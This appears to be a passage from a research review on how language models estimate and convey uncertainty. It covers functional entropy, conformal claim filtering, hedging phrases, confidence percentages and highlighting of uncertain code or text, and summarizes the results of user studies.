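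Semantic entropy needs a different way of grouping answers before it works for code. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families on 1,711 programming problems. The usual grouping tool, a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, put nearly all the programs in one group even when they did different things. The researchers replaced it with a language model that judges whether two programs would give the same outputs for every valid input, and called the result functional entropy. The table shows how well each method separated correct from incorrect programs, as AUROC ranges across the five models.

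| Language | Grouped as sentences | Grouped by function | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53 (one model 0.74) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.60–0.80 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.55–0.62 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 | 0.54–0.74 |

The Python results are much better than any that Rathnasuriya and Yang found. The two studies used different models and problems, but part of the reason is probably that none of the 17 measures in the earlier comparison grouped programs by what they do. To get this improvement, the system has to write ten extra programs and compare them, although Bouchard and colleagues found that five gave most of the benefit. If the system misreads the request the same way in all ten, its answer will again appear certain.

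### Deleting the doubtful claims

Conformal filtering of claims uses a score like those produced by the methods above to shorten an answer until the remaining claims are probably all true. Dobriban lists it among the methods that trim a model's output, citing a 2024 paper by Mohri and Hashimoto as an example. It adapts the ranking argument behind prediction sets. Suppose a hospital has 99 past answers in which experts have marked every claim as true or false.

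1. Give each claim a confidence score, by any method.
2. For each past answer, record the highest score that any of its false claims received, or zero if it had none.
3. Sort the 99 recorded numbers and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. In a new answer, delete every claim with a score of 0.8 or less.

If the new question resembles the old ones, the highest-scoring false claim in its answer has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. When it does, the filter deletes every false claim, so at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claims.

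This makes the event unusually clear: every remaining claim is true. It also applies to the answer as a whole, which avoids the problem of combining ten claims at 95% each. But the guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because the threshold then rises and the filter deletes nearly everything, and an empty answer contains no false claims. As with prediction sets, the 90% is an average over questions, so the rate could be much lower for questions about rare diseases.

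Deletion can also do harm. If the model writes "remove the patch this week" and then "but stop the blood thinner first", and only the second sentence falls below the threshold and is deleted, the remaining advice may be dangerous. Deletion suits programs even less, because a program with missing lines often won't run.

A conformal guarantee also has to cover the event the user cares about. Dobriban's main worked example uses the same ranking argument to limit how often a model refuses to answer, but a user told that the system has "a 95% guarantee" might reasonably assume that the guarantee limits errors.

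### Questions with several answers or none

All of these estimators assume that disagreement or low probability reflects something the model hasn't learned. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 estimators on five models to see what happens when the question itself is the cause. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, in which one question had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one lacked a detail needed to answer it.

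They measured success by discarding up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and tracking how the quality of the rest improved. A score of 0 means the estimator did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it discarded them in the best possible order. The table gives averages over the five models for three of the estimators.

| Estimator | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
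|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

When a question has several right answers, uncertainty can look too high. If there are $N$ equally good answers and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets $1/N$. A model asked ten times for a desert animal may name ten different ones. Semantic entropy is then 2.30, its maximum for ten samples, although all ten answers are right. Ambiguous questions tend to have the opposite effect and make uncertainty look too low. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question. Instead, they answered one reading, often with high probability and consistent samples. A model that has learned about only one *Jungle Book* film would be especially likely to do this.

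A designer can't fix both errors by rescaling the entropy, because high entropy may mean that the model doesn't know the answer or that the question has many good answers, and low entropy may mean that the model knows the answer or that it missed an ambiguity. The same problem affects code. A request to "list customers by name" could mean by first name or by surname, but a model that always writes the query for surnames will have a functional entropy of zero.

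The averages hide large differences between models. Verbalized confidence scored 0.86 for GPT-4.1 on questions with one right answer, about twice the smallest model's score, and stayed high for GPT-4.1 on questions with several. Goloburda and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering, which might notice more ambiguities. They also counted every direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, which seems harsh when a model states how it interpreted the question.

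A question's options may also not include the right answer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice medical questions. On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, so it was well calibrated overall. They then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. GPT-4o chose it more often (38%) but was more confident on average (86%).

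This test is somewhat unfair. The questions still contained enough information to determine the answer, which was missing only from the options, so a careful doctor might also reject the new option as false. "None of the above" would have been a fairer replacement. But the wording doesn't justify an average confidence of 69% when four in five of the chosen answers were wrong. GPT-5 was well calibrated on ordinary exam questions but overconfident on these.

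Current systems can estimate the probability of some events fairly well, especially the probability that a short answer to a clear question is correct. For longer or less clear requests, the estimates often still rank answers better than chance, but their values depend on the kind of question, and the ranking sometimes fails too.

### Learning what the signal is worth

People can learn to correct for AI confidence scores that are too high or too low, at least in a laboratory. Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment with coloured dots did so within 50 trials, but they found out immediately after every trial whether the AI had been right.

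Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine, a tax rule or a historical date usually isn't told whether the answer was correct. An error may surface months later, for example in a letter from the tax office, or never. If it does surface, the person may not remember how confident the chatbot sounded or know which of its several claims was wrong.

Code gives faster feedback, but only about some errors. A crash reveals an error immediately, but Bouchard and colleagues note that incorrect code can also fail silently. For example, a database query that mistakenly leaves out every customer without an order still returns a normal-looking table, and the programmer may use it for years. Programmers could therefore become good at judging the risk of a crash while learning almost nothing about the risk of a wrong result.

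Users could get feedback by checking answers themselves, but it takes many checks to learn much. Suppose a chatbot reports 95% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time, and a user checks ten of them. The chance of finding exactly one error is 27%. If the answers were right 95% of the time, the chance would be 32%, so a user who finds one error can hardly tell whether the reported confidence is accurate or misleading.

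People are also unlikely to check answers at random. If they mainly check the answers that come with doubts, they will rarely discover confident mistakes, a problem similar to that of selective labels in the courts. They may also check easy questions more often because those answers are easier to verify. Michael and colleagues found models mostly underconfident on easy questions, so a user who checked only those might conclude that the confidence scores are generally too low, and then trust them on hard questions, where they are too high.

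What users learn about a model's confidence may no longer hold after the model is updated. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence tended to be slightly higher for failing programs before this training (an AUROC of 0.44) and for passing programs after it (0.57). A user who had learned to distrust confident code from the earlier version would have been slightly wrong about the later one. Chatbot providers often replace their models, and the interface may look the same afterwards.

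Even immediate feedback can fail to help when single outcomes depend heavily on chance, as in Green and Chen's bail experiment.

Developers could do some of the learning for their users by running a model on thousands of questions with known answers and publishing how often it was right at each level of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for such figures in the technical reports of recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. OpenAI had reported calibration for GPT-4 in 2023.

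Published figures would have to be broken down by type of question to be of much use. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026), a small pilot study, tested whether GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, could tell Alzheimer-type decline from the cognitive effects of depression in invented patients. The model's confidence separated right from wrong answers well overall, with an AUROC of 0.88. But when moderate evidence of Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, though its confidence averaged 73%. Nine trials are too few to establish the size of the problem, but a doctor who saw only the overall figure would have had no reason to look for it.

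## One statement of confidence for a whole answer

The simplest way for a chatbot to express uncertainty is to attach one statement to the whole answer, such as a hedge ("I'm not sure, but"), a label ("low confidence") or a percentage. The statement helps only if readers understand it as intended and have a better option than accepting a doubtful answer. Most experiments have tested such statements on questions with one short, correct answer, where a confidence statement should be easiest to understand.

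### The calibration gap

Many chatbot answers contain no statement of confidence, so people have to judge from the text how reliable an answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; journal version 2025) measured how well people do this. The researchers took each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities. They had the model explain its answer and asked people, who never saw the internal figure, how likely the answer was to be correct.

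The calibration gap is the difference between the calibration error of the model's internal confidence and that of people's confidence in the model. In the paper's illustration, a model gives its answer a 46% probability of being correct, while a reader of its explanation puts that probability at 95%. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUROC. The table shows the AUROC values for three groups of about 40 people who read ordinary explanations.

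| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People's confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People's calibration error was also much larger than the model's in all three groups, and people generally overestimated how reliable the answers were. The models had useful information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

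The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimate. The researchers included far more low-confidence questions than usual, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot would overestimate the accuracy of these answers. But that doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the AUROC unchanged.

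In a second experiment, 179 people saw responses that began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence rose with the stated certainty, but they were also more confident after long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than after short ones (24 to 34 words). The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

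The second experiment varied the wording regardless of the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching wording to confidence, the researchers kept only the responses where the two happened to agree, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. Both gaps narrowed substantially in this subset. This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot whose wording consistently followed its confidence.

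Even in the simulation, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across the two experiments, people were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% of the time with PaLM 2, which was right 47% of the time. When people rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. Most people lacked the specialized knowledge to do better, even when they recognized that an answer was doubtful.

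The models are old (GPT-3.5 dates from 2022), so the size of the gap may well be different for current models. The effect of length probably depends less on the model, because it comes from how people read.

### Answers without hedges

An answer with no statement of confidence sounds confident. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries and only the opening words of an AI's answer. They chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. When the opening was simply "The answer is", they relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time.

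The same paper tested nine models from 2023 or earlier on 284 multiple-choice questions. Only about 5% of answers to a plain prompt contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such an expression, 65% of answers contained one, but most of the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. On average, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues trace this reluctance to training on human preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. One openly available reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. The preference data showed a much smaller bias against hedging, with hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. But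 models without this training expressed doubt more often than certainty, and models with it did the reverse.

Confident mistakes can also make people worse at using later hedges. Three more groups of 25 people answered 50 questions each, with feedback. In the first group, the AI's wording always correctly showed whether its answer was right, and people made the right choice 97% of the time. The second group saw five confident errors among the first 20 questions. They made the right choice 76% of the time on those 20 questions and only 86% afterwards, although the wording was by then fully reliable. The third group saw five needlessly hedged correct answers instead, and their rate of right choices rose from 66% to 98%. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

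### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, that was right on four of the eight questions. For one of these groups, the AI never hedged. For the other two, it hedged on half of the questions, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

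| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy compared with no hedges, while the gain from impersonal hedges was not significant. The AI was wrong half the time, and people without it were the most accurate. They also finished faster than those who saw its answers without hedges.

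It is less clear that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups. Within each group, people agreed with the AI less often when it hedged, and the drop was larger with impersonal hedges (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with first-person ones (from 79.5% to 73.4%). First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again than either impersonal hedges or none.

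The two wordings may also suggest different reasons for doubt. People who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's limitations more often (20.7%) than those who saw impersonal hedges (7.4%), who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. "I'm not sure" suggests that another source may know the answer, while "It's not clear" could mean that nobody does.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment and another as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust and accuracy, but the hedges in this experiment were not reliable. They helped because they made people rely less on a poor system when a better alternative, an internet search, was available. In the experiments by Steyvers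 and colleagues, people had no better alternative.

Random hedges could do harm if the AI were more accurate. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, random hedges would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, or roughly 70% for first-person hedges. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but most current systems would be well above both on ordinary questions, so their hedges need to appear mainly on wrong answers.

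### How likely is "likely"?

People broadly agree on the order of phrases such as "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", but they attach different probabilities to them. Zhou and colleagues found that people disagreed most about phrases between certainty and doubt. Some relied on answers with these phrases, and others looked the answers up.

One reason is that a word like "likely" covers a range of probabilities with no agreed limits. Readers narrow the range with their own expectations, so "a likely side effect" may suggest a lower probability for a mild drug than for chemotherapy. They also consider why the speaker chose the word. Most people who saw hedges in the medical experiment thought the AI had trouble answering, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. Someone who sees a hedge as legal caution has little reason to think the answer is less likely to be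 correct. Usage also varies between languages and cultures, and nearly all the experiments in this report used English speakers in the United States.

These differences can change decisions. Suppose a chatbot tells two doctors that melanoma is "unlikely". They weigh the harms the same way, and both would do a biopsy if the risk were above 10%. If one takes "unlikely" to mean 5% and the other takes it to mean 20%, only the second will do the biopsy.

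Tao and colleagues tried to assign numerical scores to hedged language. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write answers with varying degrees of doubt, and collected five ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 expressions. They used ratings from people who had followed the instructions carefully to define an acceptable range for each level of doubt, and discarded every rating outside it. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 expressions still had at least three. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, but others may have reflected real disagreement.

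A small model trained on human ratings of some expressions predicted the average rating of the others with a typical error of about 7 points. This result is useful for comparing chatbots, but it overstates how well anyone can predict a particular reader's interpretation, because the test left out the expressions people disagreed about most.

### What people think "85% confident" means

A percentage avoids the vagueness of "likely", but people may disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system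 had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

How readers interpret a single confidence label affects whether they look for errors. Suppose an answer with ten claims is labelled "85% confident". Someone who takes this as the share of claims that are accurate will expect one or two false ones and may look for them. Someone who takes it as the chance that every claim is right may accept the whole answer, and someone who thinks the system has checked the answer will probably not look for errors at all. A designer could justify several percentages for the same answer, and a reader may not know which one the designer chose.

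The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot provided. This may be partly because chatbots rarely offer such ratings.

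The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with either no indicator or one of five kinds:

- a small label showing high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
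- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

People who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The difference was statistically significant but small, and low-confidence answers still scored above the middle of the scale. Ratings differed by about the same amount between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62). People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a small confidence label than with a percentage. In many comparisons, ratings with an indicator did not differ from ratings without one.

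Once people knew whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression, while correctness had a very large one. This is not a strong argument against indicators, because a warning that an answer might be wrong is useful only for deciding what to do before finding out whether it is.

Trust fell more on average after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and suggest that indicators should err on the side of caution. Their conclusion about errors is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results, but the larger fall may partly reflect higher initial trust. If indicators are too cautious, people may waste time checking good answers or learn to ignore the warnings.

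The experiment measured only perceptions. Participants did not have to choose a dose, search for another source or risk anything by being wrong, and each saw only one answer. People with a real decision to make might pay more attention to a label. They might also rate an answer 3.62 out of 5 and still check it before taking a drug. The results therefore show that a single label does little to change first impressions of a screenshot, but they do not show whether it would prevent mistakes.

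### Percentages that people could test

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) observed people's decisions in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They divided 181 people into groups of about 20 and gave each person 60 multiple-choice questions. Most participants saw answers from a language model with a percentage beside each one. The model in the main comparison was Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. For some groups, the percentages came from a version of the model trained to predict its own errors. For others, they were random numbers.

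When the percentages were informative, people agreed with the model more often at higher percentages. They generally ignored random percentages. They could tell the difference because they learned the correct answer after each of the 60 questions, whereas people in the screenshot experiment saw at most one percentage. Average accuracy changed little. The percentages helped the weakest participants most, perhaps because they had the most to gain from following the model's better answers. The researchers call the study preliminary, and groups of 20 are too small to establish who benefits.

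### Making hedges match the model's confidence

A hedge can fit the facts or fit the model's internal confidence. Factual calibration means that answers worded as "probably" are right about as often as readers take "probably" to imply. Faithfulness means that the wording matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure the faithfulness of an answer with $N$ claims, $A_1$ to $A_N$, as

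$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{dec}$ is how decisive a claim's wording sounds, rated from 0 to 1 by another language model. To obtain $\text{conf}$, the researchers ask the same question 20 more times and measure how consistently the new answers support the claim.

Suppose a chatbot says flatly that a patch is melanoma (decisiveness 1.0), but only 60% of its other answers agree. It also says that a biopsy "might" be needed (decisiveness 0.5), and 90% of its other answers agree. The first claim is too confident by 0.4 and the second is too hesitant by 0.4, so the faithfulness score is 0.6.

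A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, without hedging, gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1, so readers can't rely on faithful hedges to reveal such mistakes. Liu and colleagues also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make hedges less faithful, so designers may have to choose between the two goals.

The measure comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), which found that models' hedges did not match the consistency of their answers, whatever the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 sets of questions and found that models still largely failed to match the two, even with a general instruction to express uncertainty. More detailed instructions to reflect on their confidence and include it in the answer improved faithfulness by up to 61% without any training.

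This improvement might look smaller to readers. The automatic decisiveness scores had a correlation of about 0.67 with human ratings, so they accounted for less than half of the variation in how decisive people found the text. Human judges preferred the new answers 83% of the time, but this doesn't show that the answers led to better decisions.

Tao and colleagues instead studied factual calibration, converting each hedge to a number and comparing it with whether the answer was right. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, asking GPT-5 mini to hedge when unsure reduced its calibration error from 0.48 to 0.34 and raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81, the same as when it gave its confidence as a number. On easier questions, hedges had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.74 for numbers. They then trained Qwen-8B, a small open model, on examples of hedged language, which made its hedges better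 calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones on several sets of questions.

Another approach is to train the confidence estimate first and then choose the words. Kapoor and colleagues gave models questions and proposed answers, and trained them to predict whether each answer was correct. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat simpler methods, including asking the model for a number. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers repeated the training with the real answers replaced by wrong ones, keeping the original grades. The estimates were worse but still surprisingly good, which suggests that part of the skill is recognizing difficult questions.

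A designer could use such estimates to choose between "I'm sure", "I'm somewhat sure" and "I'm not sure", as in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's phrase shifts from one kind of question to another, and fixed rules for choosing phrases would also address that problem. But even a chatbot that wrote "likely" only when it was 70% confident would mislead readers who take the word to mean 55% or 90%. Printing the number beside the word, with a short explanation of what it measures, would leave less to interpretation.

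## Marking the uncertain parts of a text or program

A system can mark the parts of its output that are uncertain, for example by shading them red. This shows readers which sentences to doubt, which a single percentage for a long answer does not. Marks can apply to words, claims, reasoning steps or the whole answer, and researchers call the choice between these levels uncertainty granularity. Classifiers don't involve this choice because a label such as "melanoma" has no parts to mark separately.

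Marking uncertain claims can save readers a lot of checking. Suppose a chatbot writes a report with 100 claims, 10 of them false, and marks 7 of the false claims and 13 of the true ones. A reader who checks only the 20 marked claims will find 7 errors, whereas 20 claims picked at random would contain about 2. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a way to score individual passages, points out that readers given a single score for the whole text have to check everything or nothing.

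### Highlighting code

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting on 30 programmers at a large American technology company. Each programmer did three short Python tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. The starting code for every task came from Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, and contained mistakes.

For one task, programmers saw plain code. For another, the interface highlighted tokens that Codex had been unlikely to generate (probability below about 69%). For the third, it highlighted tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. The researchers identified these by having six other programmers per task correct the same code, then selecting the tokens that at least four of them changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

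| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Reached the ten-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Programmers who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Highlighting unlikely tokens had no detectable benefit. Programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when unlikely tokens were, but their advantage over having no highlights was not quite significant (p = 0.066). With likely edits highlighted, they also added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the difference in speed, because it cut off more people in the two slower conditions.

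Programmers changed or removed 65% of the likely edits when these were highlighted, compared with 47% of the same tokens in plain code. Highlighting made less difference for unlikely tokens, of which they changed or removed 26% when highlighted and 23% in plain code. On average, they rated the usefulness of highlighting likely edits at only 3.9 out of 7, and of highlighting unlikely tokens at 2.9.

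This was a best case for highlighting likely edits, because the researchers already knew how people had corrected these programs. A practical version would have to predict edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on the records that code-completion companies already keep. But those records also include style changes and leave out mistakes that programmers never noticed.

### Why an unlikely word may be correct

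Suppose a model writes a function that adds up the prices in an order. It could call the result "total", "amount" or "order_sum", and gives each name a probability of about a third. Any of them would work, but the interface will highlight whichever one the model picks. The function should also give a discount on orders of $100 or more, but the model writes "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". The interface leaves this mistake unmarked because the model gave it a probability of 97%.

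In one of the experiment's tasks, programmers could pass every test by deleting a stray "0". The unlikely-token highlights were on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while the other method highlighted only the "0".

Neither method can highlight something that is missing. The code for that task also failed to handle a special case, which the tests did not cover. Eight of the 30 programmers removed the "0" and submitted the program without noticing the omission, including three of the nine who saw likely edits highlighted. Those three submitted sooner on average (6.8 minutes) than the others who made this mistake, which might mean that the highlight made them stop looking, but three people are too few to tell.

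In interviews, programmers disliked a single score for the whole program because it didn't help them find the errors. They also disliked exact percentages on each token and too many highlights. Several suggested marking whole lines or blocks instead, which would also avoid colouring half of an expression.

### Highlighting facts in answers

Token probability may work better for facts that have only one correct wording, such as a measurement. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* with 120 people who used a language model to look up the size of cars. In each of three tasks, participants had to choose the car with more cargo space relative to its length. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements highlighted in red if their probability was 50% or less and in green otherwise, and a third saw only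 the red highlighting.

The first two tasks were routine, and all three groups did well. In the third, the model's first answer often contained a wrong measurement. On that task, 58% of people who saw red and green highlights chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 26% of those who saw none. Highlights helped because people who saw them asked the model again. Among participants whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up question on the third task, compared with 5 of 24 on the second. Without highlights, 2 of 19 did so on either task.

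These effects are large, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first in the third task, so red usually meant a real error, and asking again usually produced the right number. Few real systems offer such a reliable signal and such an easy remedy. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of people with highlights chose the wrong car. In the paper's first experiment, which used a different model, people with an ordinary search engine answered a similar misleading question correctly 93% of the time.

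Highlighting helped less when people had no easy way to check the AI's answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The logic advice was wrong half the time. For one group, tokens in the advice with a probability below 61% appeared in pink and those below 37% in red.

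On the logic questions, highlighting made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. They also seemed to follow correct advice less often, but not significantly so. On the jar task, significantly fewer people fully adopted advice that would have improved their estimates. Final performance did not differ significantly on either task, so highlighting probably mainly made people more reluctant to follow advice in general.

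Bo and colleagues summarize reliance as the rate at which people follow helpful advice divided by the rate at which they follow unhelpful advice. Highlighting made no significant difference to this ratio, even though the ratio can improve without people getting better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. For example, if people go from following 60% of helpful advice and 40% of unhelpful advice to following 50% and 30%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.67, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points.

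Only a fixed reminder to verify the information, shown under every answer, significantly improved the ratio, and it did so only on the logic questions. This is surprising, because a fixed reminder can't show which answers to doubt. It may have made people read the reasoning more carefully. But each person answered only two logic questions, and the researchers made several comparisons, so the result needs replication.

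People seem to like coloured text when the colours are accurate. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), the most popular design coloured every phrase according to how factual it was. Some people had rated an answer as accurate despite several errors, and their trust fell when the colours revealed the errors. However, the researchers had written the answer and chosen the scores by hand, so the study did not test whether a real system could colour the right phrases.

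Highlighting the evidence for an answer carries a different risk, because a model can point to the right facts and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight the facts in a question that they used in their answers. The highlights helped people with limited time recognize correct answers faster and more accurately, but they also tended to convince people that wrong answers were right.

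### Words, steps or the whole answer

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of granularity in one experiment. The 192 participants were Americans without medical jobs, nearly all with a university degree. Each got eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. They could also click the links in the answers or search the web.

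A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information, and a quarter saw a bar showing one score for the whole answer. Another quarter saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The rest saw every word shaded by its token probability, with darker red for less likely words.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
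|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading the words significantly increased agreement with the AI, even though half the answers were wrong and a warning should have reduced agreement. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points when the AI was right and by 6 to 11 points when it was wrong, depending on which of the paper's two sets of estimates is used. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Agreement may have risen because even a false medical answer consists mostly of predictable words, so readers saw mostly pale text with a few red patches and concluded that the answer was mostly sound.

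The step scores instead led people to check less. People who saw them clicked on a link for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They did not agree with the AI more often, but they reported using its answer more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. This didn't noticeably hurt their accuracy, probably because checking such hard questions didn't help much. Checking less could do more harm where a quick search would answer the question.

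The experiment can't show that granularity caused these differences, because each level also used a different scoring method and visual design. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the model generated the other scores as text. The step diagram also included arguments for and against the answer, which may have discouraged searching regardless of the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level requires its own method in practice. That makes the displays realistic, but a designer still can't tell whether to change the level, the scoring method or the visual design. Doctors might also respond differently, since they could judge whether a marked claim was plausible.

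### Long answers and the text without marks

A long answer may contain more doubtful passages than a reader has time to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks these passages, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. The passages range from single words to whole paragraphs and include pairs of statements that seem to conflict. In one early test, a reader wondered how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968. Marking single words would miss this kind of doubt, because neither date looks wrong by itself.

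For words, sentences and paragraphs, the ranking uses the score

$$S_i = 1 - P(\text{supported} \mid x_i, g_i),$$

where $x_i$ stands for signals recorded while the model was writing passage $i$, and $g_i$ is the type of passage. The researchers trained this estimate on 7,059 passages that another model had labelled as supported or unsupported with the help of web searches. Like the likely-edit highlights for code, the score is meant to predict something the reader cares about.

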